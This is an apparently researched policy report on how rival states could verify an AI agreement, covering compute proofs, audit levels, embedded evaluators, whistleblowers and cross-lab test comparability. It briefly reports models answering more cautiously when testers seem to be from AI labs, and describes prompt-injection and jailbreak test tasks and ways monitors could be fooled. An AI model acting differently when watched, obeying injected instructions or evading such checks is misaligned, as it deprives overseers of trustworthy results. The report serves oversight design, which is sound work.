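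Those totals look like large overestimates for an audit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that a model's weights stay the same between requests, so A can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. Cankaya's system overview reports that the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens together, and a single pass over a finished reply might be enough to check it. B would also need proofs only for its sample. At 803 seconds each, one chip could produce 300 proofs in less than three days.

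Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, and nobody has worked out how to reproduce a chip's exact rounding efficiently inside a proof. Kimpson and colleagues also cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little computation, so a valid proof may be weak evidence of how much real work the chips did.

H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and they would be weak evidence if a state wanted to falsify them. Future chips could have more trustworthy counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 tiny security blocks across each chip, which would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that trustworthy counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have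 them. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms, and the ones that treaties need most are the least mature.

Enclosures protect the equipment used to prove things about a computation, but prove nothing about it on their own. Ansari argues that states should aim to detect tampering, as the IAEA does, rather than make it impossible. Cankaya's system overview proposes guards, cameras and random inspections in addition to seals.

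In a neutral data centre, A and B could run any test they agreed on against the committed model, not just check for a match or mismatch. But this would gather both states' secrets in one place, so one successful break-in could be disastrous. Putting a sealed cluster inside each of A's data centres avoids moving the secrets, but gives the guards more sites to protect.

### How soon could it work?

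Baker and colleagues found in July 2025 that states could build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could provide evidence on its own, and together they would cover one another's weak points. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expected that states could get round the three equipment-based layers until research made substantial progress. The power measurement study, which Mauricio Baker also co-wrote, supports that caution about the sensors.

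The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described two complete schemes in the same month. In the first, existing chips use confidential computing to produce the commitments. In the second, networking equipment and sealed enclosures produce them. Both schemes then use a neutral data centre to check the committed data. The report concludes that states cannot verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. In the best case, equipment outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and deploy, but the report says it is still unclear how hard, expensive and slow the second scheme would be at full scale.

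The expert estimates given earlier, from two years' work to impossible, come from the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The two-year estimate includes production at scale, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The experts may disagree partly because they assume different standards of proof. A device that catches a careless company is much easier to build than one that defeats a state with billions to spend. Cankaya's design is meant for a case between these two, a state that would cheat only if it expected to go undetected.

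Pilot projects could narrow the range. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's account of the two projects gives no results for either. The published negative findings come from other work. They include the power measurements and evidence that programs for classifying a chip's activity become less accurate when the operator disguises the work.

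Commercial demand may help with one part of the problem, which is proving which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* identifies such proof as technically tractable and useful to companies, which want to know if an insider has altered a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would sign a model's replies so that others could trace them to a particular set of weights.

More ambitious plans require verifying stronger claims. *Plan A*, a proposal for an international slowdown, includes converting data centres so that they can run models but not train them. It describes parts of this work as under way but needing more effort. A rerun can confirm that a declared program produced a result, but someone still has to decide whether the program counts as training. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because much of it is a model writing replies, just as it would for customers.

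Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection, an extreme case of breakout time shrinking as chips accumulate. Under the plan, companies would also publish techniques that nobody was allowed to use. Forethought warns that a single secret project could eventually combine the chips and the techniques to reach superintelligence within a week, in which case an audit of last month's records would come too late.

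### Applying it to clause 3

Clause 3 says that the model in service is the one that was tested, which is close to what recomputation proves best. Before testing, A sends B hashes of the weights and filters, as the rewritten clause 2 requires. For clause 3, A should also send a hash of the software that runs them. Taps at every data centre that serves the model then send B hashes of the traffic. Each day B picks 300 replies, and the sealed clusters rerun them with the committed model and A's logged settings.

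A could no longer route B's test questions to the approved model, because B picks from replies that A has already sent to real users. If A used an untested model for 1 per cent of replies, B would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it on the first day.

If A instead reserved the untested model for a ministry that sent one request in 100,000, B would have only a 67 per cent chance of catching it in a year of daily checks. B could sample more heavily from government customers, but A would be the one labelling them.

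The clause must also define "the model". A developer might compress the tested weights to save money, and recomputation would flag the compressed version as a different model. A and B should therefore list the permitted versions, each with its own hash, and decide which updates need new tests.

Some mismatches will have innocent causes. Karvonen and colleagues describe companies that offered the same open model, Kimi K2, but some of their versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version in how they used tools. An Anthropic bug that degraded replies went undetected for weeks. If even 1 per cent of honest checks failed, B would get three false alarms a day. A single mismatch should therefore lead to a request for the logs and a second rerun before anyone alleges a breach.

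This covers only the tapped cables. Before B could rely on the results, people it trusted would have to walk through A's data centres and confirm that no other cable led out.

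## Independent audits, inspectors and whistleblowers

The person looking for that extra cable could work for the developer, A's government, a private auditor or B. In a self-assessment, the developer checks its own work. In government testing, a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute tests the model, so far mostly with the developer's consent. An auditor is an outsider with access to non-public information. An inspector has a right under a law or treaty to enter without the company's consent.

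Aviation shows how self-assessment can fail even within one country. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recount in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator, but in internal surveys 39 per cent perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

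### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. Auditors might test the public model while a riskier version runs inside the company with fewer safeguards. The company might loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm when other software gives it tools and a long series of steps. The public service might be secure while thieves can reach the model's weights through a poorly guarded research system.

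An audit would therefore examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. It would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage, and harms from how people relate to AI systems, such as emotional dependence. B would probably care least about the last of these, but it would learn about the models that A's developers use internally, which clause 2 does not cover.

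Auditors would need computing records, incident reports, meeting notes, versions of the model without safeguards, and interviews with staff. If a company withheld something without good reason, the auditors would count that against the company, as financial auditors do. They would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they happened. Software would monitor settings for changes. Each certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covered, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if either changed.

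To keep auditors independent, the proposal bars lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and bans fees that depend on the result. Auditors would keep audits separate from consulting, disclose financial ties, and wait before moving to or from a company they audit.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). Higher levels require more access and leave the reader less to take on trust.

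| Level | What auditors do | Rough cost | What a reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, with some internal documents and interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's own statements, the absence of hidden systems, and that more skilled testers would not have found more |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months with partial access to the model's internals, training logs and computing records, and repeat some of the company's tests | $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
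| AAL-3, high | Stay for years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring equipment works, the hardware supply chain is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Monitor continuously with several independently chosen teams, unannounced inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown break in well-studied cryptography |

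The costs are loose estimates. AAL-1 auditors might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 audit could confirm that the company followed its release rule, which is close to what B needs for the process sentences in clause 2. AAL-3 auditors could conclude from computing records that the company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. That would help with clause 1, but it would not show whether there was a secret government project elsewhere in A.

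In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues counted the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The levels are preliminary sketches. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to test whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If auditors don't, two AAL-2 certificates may mean quite different things.

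### Could an auditor from A satisfy B?

B would need AAL-4 for the clauses that A would gain most by breaking. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and give US-China cooperation as a possible use. A lower level might be enough for clause 4, where A has less to gain by cheating.

A private auditor from A could not provide AAL-4 alone. Brundage and colleagues hope independent auditors can act as trusted intermediaries, since rival governments are unlikely to give each other deep access. But most of their proposed safeguards protect the auditor from the company it audits. A's government could still order the audit firm to stay silent, revoke its licence or threaten its staff, and a rule against owning shares would not prevent that. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues expect governments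 to take part and say audit teams may need members from several jurisdictions.

Two states could each choose one audit team and ask a neutral state to choose a third, with every team free to report its own findings. A treaty would have to make exceptions to laws that could restrict the teams' access. China requires security assessments and government approval before certain data leave the country, and American export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information. China and the United States would also start with different levels of experience with outside testing. Brundage and colleagues knew of no such testing of Chinese models before release.

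### Evaluators who stay

In September, Amodei called for slower AI development (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026), and Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei offered them the right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

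Nuclear safety offers a precedent for AI inspections. According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident inspectors can see problems that visiting inspectors miss, such as a manager overruling the safety team or staff ignoring a written rule. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors most need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

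Chiodo also fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Inspectors from B working in A's laboratories might be less prone to this, but A would be more likely to treat them as spies.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, addresses some of these worries. It asks companies to embed several organisations that they do not own and have no other significant business with. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, and should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for specified reasons.

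Companies have agreed to less than this. On 29 September the White House released an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed voluntarily (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord calls for outside assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but these missing definitions would matter at least as much to a rival state.

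A model may also behave unusually when embedded evaluators test it. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when that person appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. Evaluators can avoid this problem for models in public use by sampling replies already sent to ordinary users, as in the check for clause 3.

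### What people can reveal

Sensors and sealed computers cover only the equipment that inspectors know about. An engineer can reveal a building that a state never declared, or report that a manager told testers to stop trying after one failed attempt. Baker and colleagues distinguish whistleblowers, who reveal violations on purpose, from interviewees, who may do so by accident. They suggest letting employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer has made to the verifier. Someone who had worked on an undeclared training run could then notice that it was missing from those claims.

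*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and asylum for those who use them. Scher would extend asylum to their families. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds that people working on a secret project may be motivated to report it by their own fear of what they are building.

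Financial rewards could also encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Each award is 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions the commission collects, so a false report earns nothing. A treaty between A and B might produce no fines to share, so they would need a reward fund that paid only after inspectors confirmed a violation.

Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. If A chooses staff so loyal that each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know, each with the original 1 per cent chance, the overall chance is just under 10 per cent.

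Leaders can try to redirect employees' loyalty. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A's leader could publicly order employees to report violations of the agreement, though they might doubt the order if the same leader had approved the secret project.

Interviews are easier to arrange, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. But A could coach the interviewees or threaten their relatives. Scher suggests that A might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but having one of its officials in the room could frighten the interviewee into silence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* prefers neutral locations with guarantees of safety. It rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes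 as highly feasible within a year. Setting them up in that time is plausible, but it is harder to predict whether anyone in A would dare to speak.

Some whistleblower reports will be false. A resentful employee might invent one, or State A might plant several to discredit the reporting channel. State B should treat a report as a reason to check a particular building, date or set of chips, and should not punish State A on the report alone. The follow-up could still fail for political reasons. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its right to request a challenge inspection.

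### A rule against research

Evidence from people would matter most if A and B restricted research. For example, a fifth clause might ban work on more efficient training methods, because better algorithms keep shrinking the training runs that clause 1 has to catch. But to check compliance, B would have to look for ideas and small experiments.

Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or about 10^21 operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, eight H100s could perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

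Other factors make research easier to monitor. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Probably at most tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors would have a limited group to watch. A criminal ban would also drive away staff and investors. Scher guesses that research effort might fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

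Automating AI research could undo some of these advantages. Copies of an AI system that does research are harder to find than human researchers, have no families who could be offered asylum, and may never report their employer. But intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of scientists.

Scher describes 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main limit |
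|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small experiments leave few traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans, signed statements from staff | They do not reach organisations that nobody has declared |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what models write | Several need more research, and hidden chips escape them |
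| Spread of know-how and models | 3 | Securing algorithms, data and models that can do AI research | They prevent violations but do not detect them |

Whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements would be easy to introduce, but signed statements would do little against a highly competent cheat. Lie detectors are also available. The CIA and the National Security Agency require staff to take lie detector tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would use the results only to prompt further investigation.

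Checks on how chips are used are generally the least ready of the verification methods. Methods for proving which data trained a model need more work. Limiting chips to approved models would require each chip to produce proof of what it was running, and the closest precedent, copy protection for digital media, has a poor record. AI could review a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, but the state relying on the review would need proof that the AI had checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

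Scher warns that some mechanisms may be undesirable but does not say which to reject. Governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Sting operations, compulsory review before publication and software that monitors scientists' devices seem most open to such misuse.

One of the more promising methods is for inspectors to review the training code on large declared clusters for unfamiliar techniques. A secret group might develop a new technique on a few chips but still need such a cluster to exploit it, so inspectors could detect the technique without finding the original experiment. This would not stop anyone who had a large secret cluster, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem of all.

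B therefore could not verify with much confidence that A was obeying a general ban on research. A narrower clause could limit training on declared chips to methods on an agreed list. Automated code review could check this without showing A's code to B's inspectors, if both sides trusted the reviewer. The list would have to leave out any methods A or B wanted to keep secret from the other.

### Payment, secrets, surveillance and staff

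The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. One way this could happen is through how auditors are paid. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. After the reforms that followed, inspectors kept finding audits that relied too much on box-ticking.

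Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay AI auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They also want an independent body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does in American finance. Several governments would be able to appoint and remove the new body's board members. There is little evidence on alternative ways to pay auditors. Even if the audited company doesn't pay, an evaluator may soften a report to keep its access to the next model.

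Other industries have partly solved the problem of protecting trade secrets during inspections. Companies show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers, often in isolated rooms or through teams that take no part in competing decisions. They can also divide the secrets among several auditors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets both sides keep their data private during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. These arrangements rely partly on contracts and professional penalties. A state could not easily enforce either against a foreign inspector who had returned home, so it would have more reason to insist on automated checks or neutral staff.

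To limit surveillance of scientists, Scher suggests software that looks only for violations and passes a case to a human only when necessary. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The IAEA already does some of its nuclear safeguards monitoring less intrusively, by reading published scientific papers. Such limits would restrain the inspectors, but the scientists' own government might still use the monitoring system against scientists it disliked.

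There may not be enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting academics, accrediting auditors, automating routine work and letting lead auditors hire specialist firms. They note that product-testing laboratories multiplied once there was enough demand, and they expect wide coverage at the lower levels to be achievable.

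AAL-4 would need far more people. If A and B each had five frontier developers, and each developer needed three independent teams of 20, the agreement would require 600 auditors. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies they would be auditing.

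## Making test results comparable between developers

Even if A and B found 600 qualified auditors, two teams could test the same model and report different scores. Results are comparable when both teams measure the same property and a difference in score reflects a difference between the models. The rewritten clause 2 needs comparable results because it sets a score that a model must stay below. Without them, A can pass by testing less thoroughly than B.

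In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each ran public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the United States'. When the teams compared code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on how long the model could reason and that their software extracted its final answers differently. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

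On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans spent longer on the prompt, asked the model to reason step by step, and got 82.7. If the danger threshold had been 80, the same model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

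### What both laboratories have to fix or report

The network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, published its first guidance for evaluators, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *Best Practice* separates marking the answers from producing them. Marking should always be the same for every model, but how far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. A and B want to know the most a model can do, so they should agree on how much effort testers put in and let them adapt the prompt to each model.

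| What can differ | What A and B would fix or report |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Fingerprint of the weights, who runs them, any compression, and whether the filters are on |
| Questions | Exact version, language and translation |
| Tools | What software the model can use, and evidence that it works |
| Elicitation | Every prompt and setting the testers tried, and the hours they spent |
| Budget | Tokens, reasoning setting and time for each attempt |
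| Attempts | Number per question, and whether the score is the average or the best |
| Scoring | The marking guide, the marker, and how often human markers agree with it |
| Human baseline | Who took the same test, with what help and for how long |
| Uncertainty | Number of questions and margin of error |
| Leakage | Whether the model could have seen the answers in training or can look them up |

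Testers who adapt the prompt need separate questions to practise on. If they keep adjusting it on the questions used for the reported score, they may find a prompt that works on those questions but few others. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for practice and the rest for the reported score, but adds that the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages.

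When test answers leak into a model's training data, they can raise its score by as much as the differences that testers are trying to measure. Suppose a model would score 62 per cent on 200 unseen questions. If its training data included the answers to 32 of them and it remembered them all, it would score about 68 per cent. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

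### Budgets, attempts and broken tasks

In July 2025 the network published an exercise on AI agents, in which testers changed one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models hacking tasks from two public sets, Cybench and the easier Intercode. The choice of task set affected the results most, while rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference.

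Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent as testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F's score hardly changed, perhaps because other settings already limited its randomness. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but the detailed results point to E.) Using the same temperature for every model would therefore have looked fair but put one of them at a disadvantage.

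Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes with these models, but that result does not hold for stronger models. No model tested by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. About 8 per cent of the institute's cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing budget, with no plateau.

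An equal budget can therefore make two results comparable and still leave both too low. It also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may matter most for judging danger. A and B could ask for scores at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens. If the score was still rising at the highest budget, they would know the test had not reached the model's limit.

Test results depend on the number of attempts, even when the budget is the same. Over ten attempts at each Intercode task, Model F solved 57 per cent of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did so for 49 per cent. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average score on that task is 20 per cent, but its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 89 per cent. The 89 per cent figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

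Some failures came from the test itself. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, but accept that the faults may have lowered the scores. B would need the full logs to check for such faults.

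### Who marks the answers

Many tests have no single right answer, and testers often use another AI model to mark the replies. The network checked this method in its February 2025 exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy and copyright violations, or tried to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. An AI judge marked each reply as acceptable or not, and people then marked the same replies.

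The judge's marks differed from the human markers' on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. The most common cause was that the model gave harmful help after a warning, and the judge marked the reply acceptable because of the warning. The human markers found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's, so the judge's error rate in Japanese was larger than the average gap between the two models.

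Even a faithful translation can change what a question tests. One prompt about copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired, so there was nothing wrong with a reply that helped.

Agents proved harder to judge in the other part of the July 2025 exercise, where Singapore led tests of whether two models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information while using tools. The tests used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases and the other in about 23 per cent. One AI judge disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Both judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people.

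Some of the tasks hid malicious instructions in material that the agent had to read. Both models did better on these in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and predicted that they would become less safe as their Farsi improved. A high safety score can therefore come from a lack of ability. A and B should record whether the model refused, ignored the instruction or tried and failed, because only the first two reveal much about its safeguards.

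The report's own figures also differ slightly. The chapter on Farsi gives one model's English pass rate as 57.1 per cent, and the chapter on French gives it as 60. With 156 tasks, that is a difference of four or five tasks, which could come from how the teams counted unclear cases. The gap would still matter if the danger threshold fell between the two figures.

### Telling 62 per cent from 68

Suppose that a laboratory in A reports a score of 62 per cent on 200 questions and a laboratory in B reports 68 per cent on another 200 of the same difficulty. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

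√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The standard error of the difference is 4.8 percentage points. At the usual 95 per cent level, the laboratories can rule out chance only if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 9.3 points. The observed difference is 6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from A's model being 3 points better to B's being 15 points better.

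Each laboratory would need about 1,000 questions, rather than 200, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. If the laboratories followed the rule of thumb above and kept only 50 of their 200 questions for the reported score, the standard error of the difference would double to about 9.5 points.

It is cheaper to give both models the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and when both models face them, that source of chance largely cancels out. What matters then is how many questions only one of the models gets right. If B's model alone answers b questions correctly, A's model alone answers c, and there are n in total, the standard error is

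√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose both models get the same 116 questions right and the same 56 wrong, while only B's model gets another 20 right and only A's model gets the remaining 8 right. The scores are still 68 and 62 per cent, but the standard error of the difference falls to 2.6 points, so the 6-point difference is now significant. If the models had disagreed on more questions, with only B's model right on 40 and only A's right on 28, the standard error would have been 4.1 points and the difference would again not have been significant. The laboratories therefore have to exchange results for each question, because they cannot tell from the totals how often the models disagree.

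Repeating each question reduces the effect of chance on a model's replies. In the July 2025 cyber tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Repetition doesn't correct for a choice of questions that happens to suit one model. Statistical models can separate these sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show in a NIST publication. None of these methods would have corrected Singapore's original GSM8K score, because its software made a systematic error, and adding questions would have made the wrong score look more precise.

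### What the institutes agree on

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China is not a member, so the network has not yet had to settle a dispute over test results between the two leading AI powers.

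The members set out what they agreed on in February 2026, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the main points. The members agreed that evaluators should say what a test is for before running it, report enough detail for others to repeat it, describe each test separately and state how uncertain the result is. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be, how much evaluators should disclose, or how to test a whole system as opposed to the model inside it.

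The July guidance turns some of this into instructions, such as keeping full logs and recording the exact version of the test code. But it covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, most problems specific to testing agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and how to interpret results, all of which Clause 2 needs. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

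NIST's guidance is also voluntary. Its draft AI 800-2, which the network's document builds on, was open for comment until the end of March 2026. It covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results, and notes that automated tests work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable, as ExecutiveGov reports. In August, NIST (2026) asked people who run evaluations and people who use the reports to comment on another draft, AI 200-2. An independent standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators, including enough access, time and computing power, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results.

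Reporting everything would conflict with keeping the questions private. The Canadian institute favours being as open as possible about methods, except for material such as questions about biological weapons. That approach works where readers trust the evaluator, but B would want more assurance. A and B could therefore exchange hashes of the questions before testing and let a small joint team read the questions afterwards.

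Countries also have limited experience of running tests together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published joint exercises, none after July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent tests, but the records do not show it running any model, nor do they show Canada running one in any of the three exercises. The records cannot show whether either country wanted a larger role. Partners who trust one another can divide the work this way, but if one state ran every test and another only wrote questions, the second would have to take the first's word for the scores.

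For the February 2025 cyber tests, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on the prompts before they started, and the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time later. Those members wanted their results to match, whereas A and B might each defend the settings that favoured its own developers. A and B would therefore have to agree on the settings before either knew the scores.

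### One danger line, several definitions

Even when test scores are comparable, developers set their own thresholds for judging them. A developer may call a level of ability "high" or "critical" in its safety framework, but that label does not show whether another developer would classify the same model that way. For help with biological weapons, the threshold's definition has to specify who receives the help, what they could have done without it, what they are trying to make and how much improvement counts.

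In a hypothetical trial, novices attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills, and 20 of 100 succeed with a search engine, compared with 35 of 100 with the model. One developer defines "high" as an improvement of at least 10 percentage points, so the model is above its threshold. Another defines it as at least doubling the success rate, so the same model is below its threshold because the rate rose by a factor of only 1.75.

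The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose another group of novices uses last year's best public model and 30 of 100 succeed. Measured against that group, the new model adds only 5 points and is below both lines. A developer that always compares its model with the previous one could release five in a row, each 5 points better than the last, without reaching a 10-point line, even though the fifth would be 25 points better than the search engine.

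"Critical" could mean a larger improvement for the same novices, or help that lets a trained biologist make something new. A trial with novices provides little evidence about the second. A and B therefore cannot adopt their developers' labels unchanged. They would need to write one definition, with a fixed baseline and a named group of users, and require every developer to report against it, regardless of the label used in the developer's own framework.

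### Fixed tests and adaptive experts

Even a well-defined line needs a test that can still measure the models near it. UK AISI has long used a fixed set of cyber tasks, the longest of which would take a human 12 hours, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. This lets it compare models released months apart. UK AISI reports that two 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks even with the cap. The institute could tell they were better than earlier models but not by how much. Without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate the measure at all, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

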